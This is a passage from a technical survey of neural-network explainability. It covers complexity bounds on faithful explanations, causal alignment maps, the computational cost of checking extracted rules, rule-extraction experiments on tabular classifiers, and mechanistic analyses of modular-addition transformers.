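Even between universal languages, the constant can be larger than the rest of the description. Suppose one language has 1,000 built-in terms that each take 1,000 bits to define in the other. The interpreter is then about a million bits long, and a 500-bit description in the first language may need a million bits in the second. The theorem is useful when the objects grow and the languages stay fixed. But when the rules describe a single network, translating its features into familiar words may take up nearly all of the description. A grade 4 feature, such as whether a toy is woven or smooth, has no translation.

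### Exact descriptions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this measure to explanations. The paper defines an explanation as any function g that approximates the network's function f, and K(g) is its complexity. The central theorem is that an explanation without errors is at least as complex as f. This is nearly true by definition, because if g and f give the same answer on every input, they are the same function, and a program for one is a program for the other.

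Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. That is right if "the model" means the function, but not if it means the weights. The frozen layer that identified red toys had eight units and 40 weights and biases, or 1,280 bits at 32 bits each, but its function can be stated as "red". Adding a thousand units with output weights of zero would greatly lengthen the list of weights without changing the function.

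The training procedure gives another upper limit on K(f): the length of a program that contains the training code, the data and the random seed, and that retrains the network and runs it. This program reproduces f exactly if training is repeatable to the last bit. For modular addition, a few lines of code generate all the data, so the program might take only a few thousand characters however many weights the network has, but it would not explain how the network works. K(f) is a lower limit on the length of exact descriptions, and the shortest exact ruleset may be far longer, because a short program can run for hours while a ruleset over a fixed list of atoms must include every step.

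Rao also states results for explanations that make some errors, and several of them are wrong. According to one lemma, any explanation simpler than f has a positive average error. This is false when some inputs have zero probability. Suppose a network follows a simple rule for every real patient but gives arbitrary answers for records with an age above 200, which never occur. The simple rule then has an average error of zero, although K(f) may be very large. The lemma does hold when there are finitely many inputs and all of them can occur, but a single error in a million inputs is enough to satisfy it.

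Another theorem concerns a random yes/no function of n attributes. It claims that, with high probability, any explanation whose complexity is more than slightly below 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A simple counterexample is to store three quarters of the function's table and, for the remaining inputs, always give whichever answer is more common among them. This description is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs, and its complexity is only about 0.75·2ⁿ bits. The mistake is at the end of the proof, where Rao multiplies the chance that a given explanation matches a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs by the number of explanations of complexity at most k. The chance is at most about 2 to the power −0.18·2ⁿ and the number can be nearly 2ᵏ⁺¹, so the product is small only if k is below about 0.18·2ⁿ.

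The corrected theorem still gives a useful bound. For twenty attributes, 0.18·2²⁰ is about 189,000 bits, while a ruleset of size 10,000 can be described in about 163,000 bits. So for almost every function of twenty attributes, no ruleset of that size reaches even 75% fidelity when all inputs are equally likely.

Rao's results on smooth functions need a similar correction. If a function of d numbers between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, one can approximate it to within 0.1 by storing one value for each cell of a grid. That takes 64 cells for two numbers and about 1.1 trillion for ten. Rao states a lower bound meant to show that this growth is unavoidable for every such function. Some functions with many inputs do need long descriptions, but a constant function is also smooth in this sense, and a tiny program computes it exactly.

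### From a hard task to a long description

None of this shows that useful networks compute complex functions. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to derive it from the difficulty of the task. They consider an AI that gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability Q(y|x). An explanation e is *completely faithful* if a fixed program can compute these probabilities from it to any precision. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, |e| the number of characters in the explanation, and L the number of bits per character (7 for plain ASCII text). Then, for every question and answer,

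−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where the constant c is negative and doesn't depend on the AI, the question or the answer.

The proof uses the explanation to print the answer y. Given the probabilities, a standard coding method assigns each answer a codeword of at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits, so an answer with probability 1/1,024 gets at most 14 bits. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together print y, so their total length is at least that of the shortest program for y. Averaged over questions, this inequality means that four things can't all be true: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that complete faithfulness must be given up in most applications, and that rules for governing AI should assume it will be.

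However, the inequality is weak when applied to one question at a time. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of the answer plus a constant. For a yes/no classifier that length is one bit, so the inequality puts no useful limit on the explanation. For a chat system, a 500-word answer has 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits, at 4.6 letters per word (the figure Suzuki and Wang use) plus a space. Even if the answer were incompressible and the system gave it with certainty, the inequality would require an explanation of just under 2,800 characters, or fewer after subtracting the constant c, and an explanation of that length is not hard to read.

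The limit is weaker still when a question has many good answers. The average codeword can't be shorter than the entropy of the answers, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pick one of them at random. If a short program can compute the distribution of good answers, their average complexity is also close to the entropy, so the codewords alone satisfy the inequality. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nothing about the explanation's length follows from entropy alone. The inequality matters when answers are complex without being random. Their example is a question whose only right answer is a long incompressible string.

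Their conclusion becomes stronger if we ask many questions at once. A description of the whole network has to work for all questions, so we can treat a list of a million questions as one question and the list of answers as one answer. Suppose a network recites a million random ten-digit phone numbers without error. Each number carries 33.2 bits, so a faithful description of the network needs at least 33 million bits, or about 4.7 million characters. For a yes/no classifier, if the question lists every input, the answer is the full table of outputs, and the inequality reduces to Rao's theorem, apart from small terms. An exact description has to contain every fact the network has learned that the rest of the description doesn't imply, and no choice of atoms avoids this if the atoms' definitions count toward the description's length.

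Such a description may still be readable. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability because people can only read so much. At 238 words a minute without a break, a person reads about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 14 years. They also consider long texts that are readable because they are regular, but reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. However, a phone book is neither short nor regular, and people still understand how it works. A ruleset with twenty rules and a large lookup table might be just as understandable, because the reader needs to understand only the rules.

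The inequality also applies only to complete faithfulness. A lower limit on the length of exact descriptions implies nothing about descriptions that are very nearly exact, as one of Suzuki and Wang's examples shows. The example takes a simple probability distribution and moves a tiny amount of probability from one string to another that is extremely complex. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify the complex string, so it can be arbitrarily long, while the short description of the original distribution remains arbitrarily close to correct.

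### Atoms that do the network's work

All these limits assume that the definitions of the atoms count toward the length of the ruleset. If they don't, and atoms may be arbitrary functions of the activations, practically any network has a short ruleset that passes every test of faithfulness. The atom "the network would keep this toy" was enough to match the network's outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for mechanisms in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

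They test whether a network matches an algorithm, such as a ruleset with intermediate predicates, by using interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between two runs. A network may spread a predicate's value over many units, so a researcher first applies an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher then swaps one or more coordinates, maps the result back to activations and lets the network finish its run.

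Most researchers use only linear maps to match a network to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof requires mild assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

A map with this much freedom can work like a lookup table if every input produces its own pattern of activations, because the pattern then identifies the input. The map can put the value of the algorithm's first predicate into the first coordinate even if the network never computes that predicate. After a swap, it can send the coordinates back to whatever activations make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The ruleset then describes computation done by the map rather than by the network.

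Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments that introduced distributed alignment search, which finds linear maps by gradient descent. With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on networks with random, untrained weights. In one of the original tasks, comparing pairs of objects, the first layer had been easier to match than later ones, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear maps.

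Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Models with random weights can't do this task, yet the maps matched them to the algorithm with 100% accuracy. The smallest trained models can't do it either, and they could also be matched to the algorithm. A perfect score on a trained network is therefore no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

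### Several mechanisms in one network

A network can match several mechanisms even without such powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a program to list all the candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, the parity of two attributes, without error. An algorithm can compute XOR in more than one way. It can check whether at least one attribute holds and whether both do, and answer "yes" if at least one holds but not both. Or it can check whether only the first attribute holds and whether only the second does, and answer "yes" if either is true.

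Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways, and Méloux et al. tried both. The first way starts with a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that gives the same answers as the full network, and interprets its units as logic gates. They found many circuits that computed XOR without errors, and for any given circuit they found several interpretations consistent with its activations. The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of units that hold its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network in several places with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

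XOR is an extreme case, since it has only four inputs and so only sixteen ordered pairs of runs to swap between, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. Still, the result shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique mechanism. Outputs alone could not distinguish between the 10¹⁸ chains of predicates for the parity of twenty attributes. Interventions can rule out many candidates, but more than one may remain.

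### Restricting the map or counting its length

One response is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues note that their result then no longer applies. A direction in a layer of 512 units has 512 numbers, so it can't serve as a lookup table for millions of arbitrary inputs. The restriction is justified if networks store their features linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which some features are not stored that way. Researchers will miss those features if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

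Another response is to count the map as part of the ruleset, because it defines the ruleset's atoms. In an untrained network, the map has to supply the computation that the network lacks, so the total is no shorter than a description of the algorithm alone. A trained network that already does part of the computation should need a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues found this in Pythia, where the map needed for a perfect score became less complex as training went on. One could therefore compare the map for a trained network with the map for an untrained copy, and count only the reduction in length as evidence about the mechanism. This seems to me the best available reply, though the invariance theorem limits it. A map's length depends on the language used to write it, and for a small network the choice of language could determine which of two mechanisms looks simpler.

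Méloux and colleagues also discuss no longer requiring a single explanation. Researchers could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. Two different accounts of the XOR network might both meet that requirement. Researchers who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

### The cost of checking

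Even a short ruleset with well-defined atoms can be hard to check. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each rule has the form "if the input satisfies one condition, the output satisfies another". The conditions may compare single numbers with thresholds, compare weighted sums with thresholds, or require m of n such tests to hold. Wurm proved that, for each type of condition, deciding whether the rules hold for all inputs is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, but no known method can always find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time.

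The proof translates SAT problems into networks. For any list of clauses with three parts each, Wurm constructs a network with one input per variable. When all inputs are between 0 and 1, its output reaches 1 only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the SAT problem has no solution. Anyone with a fast way to check such rules could solve every SAT problem quickly. The rule is very short, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

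The proof also shows which cases are manageable. If we know which ReLU units are on, the network is a linear function, and checking a rule means solving a system of linear inequalities, which is fast. A network with 20 units has at most 2²⁰ on/off patterns, so a program that takes a millisecond per pattern could try them all in about 17 minutes. With 50 units, it would take more than 35,000 years. But many patterns may never occur. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, each unit switches on or off along a line, and 50 lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions. Rules with narrow conditions are also easier to check, because most units don't switch within a small region.

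Checking takes much less work if high fidelity is enough. By a standard bound, about 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network is, though such a sample can easily miss a rare failure. Testing a mechanism exhaustively takes far more work than testing outputs, because each swap involves two inputs, and with twenty yes/no attributes there are about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers often estimate interchange intervention accuracy from random samples instead.

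Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is *consistent*, meaning that some network obeys all of them, and whether it is *exhaustive*, meaning that it allows at most one output for each input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for the three types of rule above. They are easy for rules such as "raising this input never lowers that output", but only because any network with a constant output obeys every such rule, so these rules are always consistent and never exhaustive.

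A final theorem shows that no finite set of threshold, weighted-sum or m-of-n rules can fully determine a ReLU network with a numerical output, unless the output is constant. For any such set, there is a small box of inputs in which the output varies but each rule's condition either always holds or always fails. Added layers can shift inputs slightly within this box before the rest of the network processes them. The new network computes a different function, but in the box it only gives outputs that the old one also gave there, so it obeys the same rules.

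This limit comes from the form of the rules, which can only restrict the output to a fixed set of values. If a rule may also give the output as a formula, such as 2x + 1, a finite list can describe the network exactly, with one rule for each on/off pattern. A yes/no classifier made of ReLU units doesn't need such formulas. Its decision boundary is flat within each pattern, so finitely many rules over weighted sums reproduce it exactly, although there may be as many rules as patterns.

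## Experiments on small classifiers with known input attributes

When a network receives a few attributes with a few possible values each, rules can describe it exactly without testing weighted sums. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a program that turns a trained ReLU network of this kind into a list of rules over attribute values. The worked example is a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big).

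### The tomato network

The network has one input for each value. For colour, x₁ is 1 for red and x₂ is 1 for yellow. For size, y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1 for small, medium and big. All other inputs are 0. Two hidden units compute

n₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + 2y₂ + 2y₃ − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2y₁ + 3y₂ + 3y₃ − 5)

and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0.

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so x₁ + x₂ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1. Substituting these gives simpler sums:

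n₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 1)

For a yellow tomato, neither sum can be above 0, so both units are off. For a red tomato, both units equal y₂ + y₃, which is 0 if the tomato is small and 1 otherwise. The total n₁ + n₂ − 1 is therefore 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and −1 for all others. The rules, which have a size of 4, are "if red and medium, ripe; if red and big, ripe; otherwise not ripe".

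The two hidden units have different weights, but their values match for all six possible tomatoes. Each is on exactly when the tomato is red and not small, so it is a grade 2 feature with a two-atom definition. If the program used "not small" as a test, the ruleset would shrink to size 2, but it writes a separate rule for each tomato size.

For larger networks, the program starts with the first hidden layer. It fixes attribute values one at a time, always in the same order, and stops as soon as the fixed values determine whether a unit is on. Under each resulting rule, the unit's output is either 0 or a known linear function of the inputs. For a unit in a later layer, the program combines the rules of the units that feed into it, adds up their linear functions using the network's weights, and splits each combined rule wherever the new unit switches on or off.

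These steps are all exact, so the rules agree with the network on every input. Older decompositional methods treated each hidden unit as fully on or fully off and lost the difference between an activation of 1 and one of 3. NN2Rules approximates S-shaped units in the same way, so its guarantee holds only for ReLU layers. It is still a counterexample to the claim in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) that extracting rules after training introduces "an irreducible fidelity gap", although the claim is true of methods that approximate the units.

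The number of rules can multiply when the program combines units. If six units feed into another and each has 20 rules, there are 20⁶ = 64 million ways to pick one rule from each. The fixed order of attributes rules out most of these, because two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and combining them gives the longer one. At most 6 × 20 = 120 cases remain, but each may split again in each later layer. The fixed order also splits some short rules into several longer ones. If colour comes first, a rule about big tomatoes has to appear once for red and once for yellow.

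### How many rules exact agreement takes

Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public datasets. The networks predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable. They tested the full list of rules and a shortened list with only the rules that cover at least one training example. They compared both lists with an ordinary decision tree trained on the data and with a simple version of TREPAN trained on the network's answers to the same examples. The table gives fidelity on test examples.

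| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules (full list) | Rules (shortened) | Fidelity (shortened) | Fidelity (TREPAN) | Fidelity (ordinary tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 82.0% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 93.1% |

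The full list has a fidelity of 100% on all four datasets, but it isn't always short. For income, the training data has 1,793 different high-earning profiles and the list has about seven times as many rules, so most of it covers combinations of attributes that no training example has. Dropping 96% of those rules lowers fidelity on the test data by less than one percentage point.

Shortening the list reduces fidelity much more under a different distribution. The program fixes attributes in one order and stops once the answer is certain, so no two rules cover the same combination of values. The shortened income list omits 12,249 rules and therefore gives the wrong answer for at least 12,249 of the 108,864 possible inputs. If all combinations were equally likely, its fidelity would be at most 88.7%.

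Lal and Mithal don't report the sizes of the trees, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the shortened list or TREPAN gives more fidelity for the same amount of reading. They do report fidelity on the test examples that the network got wrong, which matters for debugging. On income, the shortened list matches 98.2% of the network's wrong answers and TREPAN matches 85.5%. On nursery, TREPAN does better, with 87.5% against 53.1% for the shortened list. Both do badly on cars (53.8% for the shortened list and 38.5% for TREPAN), though these percentages are consistent with a total of only 13 errors. A ruleset that matches a network's correct answers but not its mistakes may describe the task rather than the network, and high overall fidelity can hide this when the network is rarely wrong.

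### Bins choose the vocabulary

NN2Rules needs attributes with a fixed list of values, so Lal and Mithal first divided each numerical attribute into three ranges. For the income data, they also dropped five attributes and reduced country of origin to "US" and "non-US". The network therefore could not distinguish between ages in the same range. The rules are exact for this network, but a network trained on ages in years could have features that depend on differences within a range. Those features would be grade 4 over the three-range vocabulary.

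El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that extraction methods typically need a step like this to make continuous inputs or outputs discrete. Finer ranges lose less information but give the rules more cases to cover. Dividing one of the income attributes into thirty ranges instead of three would raise the number of possible inputs from 108,864 to over a million. The number of rules need not grow as fast, because many neighbouring ranges may get the same answer.

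### Counting atoms in the 1990s

Early methods that wrote flat rules for each unit often produced hundreds of them. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs, even though they allowed at most four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik's main test was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Their SUBSET algorithm extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from the promoter networks, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions from networks for a second DNA task.

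Towell and Shavlik's alternative, the M-of-N method, produces rules of the form "if m of these n conditions hold". It groups a unit's incoming links by weight, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops groups that don't affect the unit. It then retrains the units' thresholds and writes the rules. The method reduced a promoter network with about 3,000 links, trained on all the examples, to nine rules. Five of the nine compare weighted counts with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

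The shorter M-of-N rules were also more faithful to the networks' outputs. On training examples, they agreed with the promoter networks 99% of the time, compared with 87% for SUBSET. On unseen sequences, their accuracy did not differ significantly from the networks'. But they matched only 10% of the promoter networks' few wrong answers, so here too the agreement came almost entirely from correct answers.

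An artificial task, deciding whether exactly two of six conditions hold, shows more clearly how much counting shortens the rules. Flat rules need one rule for each of the 15 pairs, and each rule has to test all six conditions, for a total size of 90. With counting tests, the description is "at least two of the six, and not at least three", which has a size of 12. The gap grows quickly with the number of conditions, and "at least ten of twenty" took 184,756 flat rules.

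Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. Counting rules may suit promoters because a protein can form hydrogen bonds with DNA at several sites, and a promoter can become active if enough of these bonds form. They also say that if training requires a concept for which the network has no named unit, training changes the existing units to compensate, and their old names no longer fit. Adding unnamed hidden units would avoid this, but then someone has to work out what the new units mean.

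Craven and Shavlik used counting tests in TREPAN's decision trees. TREPAN always expands the branch with the largest estimated gain in fidelity, calculated as the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those that the tree classifies differently from the network. The table compares its trees with those that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learn directly from the data. C4.5 tests one attribute at a time, while ID2-of-3 uses counting tests like TREPAN's. Size is the number of symbols in the tests.

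| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN size | C4.5 size | ID2-of-3 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both alternatives on all four tasks. ID2-of-3 used the same counting tests and grew the largest trees, so those tests alone don't explain why TREPAN's were small. TREPAN could consider at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test, because it could invent examples and have the network label them. Craven and Shavlik also limited its trees to 15 tests, which accounts for part of their small size. Trees this small still had a fidelity of 86% to 96%.

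### Deeper networks

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended decompositional extraction to networks with several hidden layers. It first grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer, with tests such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". It then grows trees that predict the result of each test from the previous layer's activations, and repeats this back to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the resulting rules into one another until only input attributes remain, deleting contradictory rules as it goes.

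DeepRED's intermediate rules use tests on hidden units as invented predicates. It then removes these predicates by substitution, leaving flat rules that test only the input attributes. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand that computes the parity of eight attributes. DeepRED recovered its function exactly, with 128 rules and 1,024 atom occurrences, which is the minimum for flat rules. A ruleset that kept intermediate parities as predicates would need only 28 atom occurrences.

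The hidden layers still helped DeepRED find the function. DeepRED used only 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and a decision tree trained on the network's outputs for the same inputs did no better than guessing on the rest. The network combines attributes in pairs, so DeepRED needs inputs that cover every combination of values within each pair, but not every combination of all eight attributes. For a similar network with four attributes, four well-chosen inputs out of sixteen are enough.

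The other results were mixed. Of 141 runs on five networks, 65 ran out of memory or time, mostly because the number of intermediate rules grew too large during substitution. On one artificial task, whose true rule compares attributes with each other, DeepRED's best ruleset was shorter and more faithful than the ordinary tree's. On a similar task that suits decision trees, the ordinary tree did clearly better. Pruning unimportant inputs before extraction shortened most rulesets. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, from the same group, later retrained networks to make rules easier to extract (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*).

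### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies measure or optimise the size of rulesets as well as their fidelity. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared their tree-based method with TREPAN and four other methods on eight datasets, measuring fidelity, the number of rules and their average length. CORTEX produced fewer rules, which were also shorter on average, and its predictions were competitive with those of the other tree-based methods.

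*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rulesets by repeatedly recombining and altering the best ones. One version of the search rewards agreement with the network and having few conditions, and it keeps a range of rulesets for which neither can improve without the other getting worse. On three medical datasets, rewarding brevity made the rules much simpler. Ruleset sizes aren't directly comparable with those of flat rules, because a condition may compare two attributes or raise one to a power, and the rules vote with numerical weights that the condition count leaves out.

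Kodavanti and colleagues also report that their rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, particularly on unusual inputs. That may be welcome to someone who wants a good classifier, but the rules describe the network less faithfully when they correct its errors.

Some papers infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.3% for its best network and 94% for the rules extracted from it, and treats such close figures as a sign of high fidelity. If both figures come from the same test examples, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3%, if the network and the rules never err on the same input, to 97.7%. Wurm notes a related confusion in the literature, where "fidelity" often means agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

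Two papers from 2025 come closer to the mechanism question because they write rules for a network's internal features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to split hidden activations into features, then searches for a rule over the input attributes that describes when each feature is active. On income data, the rule for one feature is "not married, education level below 13 and capital gain at most 8,028". It covers 76% of the people for whom the feature is active. Four other rules cover 45% to 61%, and for some features the search finds no meaningful rule. The features with rules seem to lie between grades 2 and 3, because their short definitions are roughly right and exact ones may be much longer.

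In *XNNTab* (2025), which takes the same approach, the rules average only 2.4 conditions each, but the network's answer is a weighted sum of many features. On one dataset, 19 of the 57 features are active for a typical decision, so a person has to read about 46 conditions to understand it. On another dataset, a typical decision has 3 active features.

### From columns to pixels

Most of these datasets are tables whose columns people had already defined, such as a person's age or a car's price. Towell and Shavlik's promoter networks received raw DNA sequences, but each position was counted from the point where the cell would start to read the gene, so an atom such as "T at position −36" refers to the same relative place in every promoter. DeepRED's image task was to tell handwritten ones from other digits using 784 pixels. DeepRED finished only 4 of 21 runs on this task, all after pruning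 the inputs. It finished 26 of 36 runs on a letter-recognition task where the inputs were 16 numerical attributes computed from each letter's image, even though that network had more hidden units. The inputs may not explain the whole difference, because the digit task also had about ten times as many training examples, and large training sets caused all the runs that exceeded the time limit.

Short rulesets with high fidelity are thus common when there are few attributes and each has a fixed meaning. In the letter task, the rules used quantities that someone had already computed from the pixels. A network that receives raw pixels has to compute such quantities itself. Rules over single pixels have no atoms for these quantities, and moving a digit two pixels to the left changes which atoms hold even though the digit is the same. Text poses a similar problem when each atom specifies a word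 and its position, because moving a phrase changes which atoms hold but may not change the phrase's meaning. The experiments on tables can't show whether the features that a network computes from pixels or text have short definitions.

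## Experiments on small networks whose internal computation has been worked out

Researchers have worked out the internal features of a few small networks, and many of these features have no everyday name. The best-studied of these networks do addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, sums that reach 113 start again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. It has a single layer with 512 ReLU units and four attention heads, which carry information from one input position to another. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got almost all the others right too.

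The output question has an easy answer here: "add the two numbers, and if the result is 113 or more, subtract 113". If the rules may test only atoms such as "a is 100", they amount to a lookup table with 12,769 rules and 25,538 atom occurrences. Neither describes what the network does. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works in three steps:

1. The input layer represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around a circle in a different order.
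2. The attention heads and ReLU units combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the results for all the frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it. The trained network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores near 1 at some frequencies scores much lower at others.

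There is no everyday word for cos(2π·14a/113). Using only atoms such as "a is 100", we need a list of 57 values of a just to define when this quantity is positive, but the definition is one short expression if cosines are allowed. As with the running parities, the feature moves from grade 3 to grade 2 once the reader knows the right intermediate concept.

### Testing the description

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by *ablation*, which means deleting or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Assigning equal probability to each of the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73.

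| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |

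Deleting any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, but deleting any other frequency did not. No one could have predicted these effects from the schoolbook rule, because none of its steps corresponds to a frequency.

Two of the replacements in the table improved the network. This is good evidence that the description covers the part of the network responsible for its performance, but it also shows that the description is incomplete. The weighted sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores, and most of the remaining 5% seems to hurt performance slightly. For 79 of the units, no single-frequency formula met the threshold that Nanda and colleagues set for a good fit. Five frequencies and a few identities summarise the network as a whole, but describing each unit would take several coefficients for each of the 433 formulas, or a few thousand numbers in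 total.

The network came to fit this short description during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. The circular features then formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The network was right on the training pairs both before and after the jump, so nobody could have told from those outputs alone whether it was using some 3,800 memorised answers or a short formula.

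Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Their networks never grokked without it or some similar pressure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how these features emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training strengthens whatever the random initial weights happened to favour.

### The clock and the pizza

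Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b. Attention can do this, but a layer of ReLU units has no direct way to multiply two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained networks on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them at a constant value. The networks with fixed attention still learned the task, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that these networks used a different algorithm, which they named the "pizza". They called the earlier algorithm the "clock".

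On a clock face, the pizza algorithm would add 10 and 3 by finding the midpoint of the straight line between those two hours. This midpoint lies on the line that crosses the clock from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints for 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and every other pair that sums to 1 on a clock fall on the same line. Pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on the line from 1 to 7. The network can therefore find the sum by checking which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

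Averaging two points takes no multiplication, and the remaining steps need only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute. If t is half the angle of the sum, then |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t, the cosine of the full angle. The score for answer c is about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score multiplied by the distance from the midpoint to the centre. This extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when the two points are opposite each other. For example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, the centre of the clock, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, 6 and 8.

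Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted a constant-attention network to a single circle, it failed completely at particular values of a − b, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. For the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75%. That network's scores also responded almost identically to small changes in a and in b (a similarity of 99%), as the pizza formula predicts, while the similarity was only 33% with ordinary attention.

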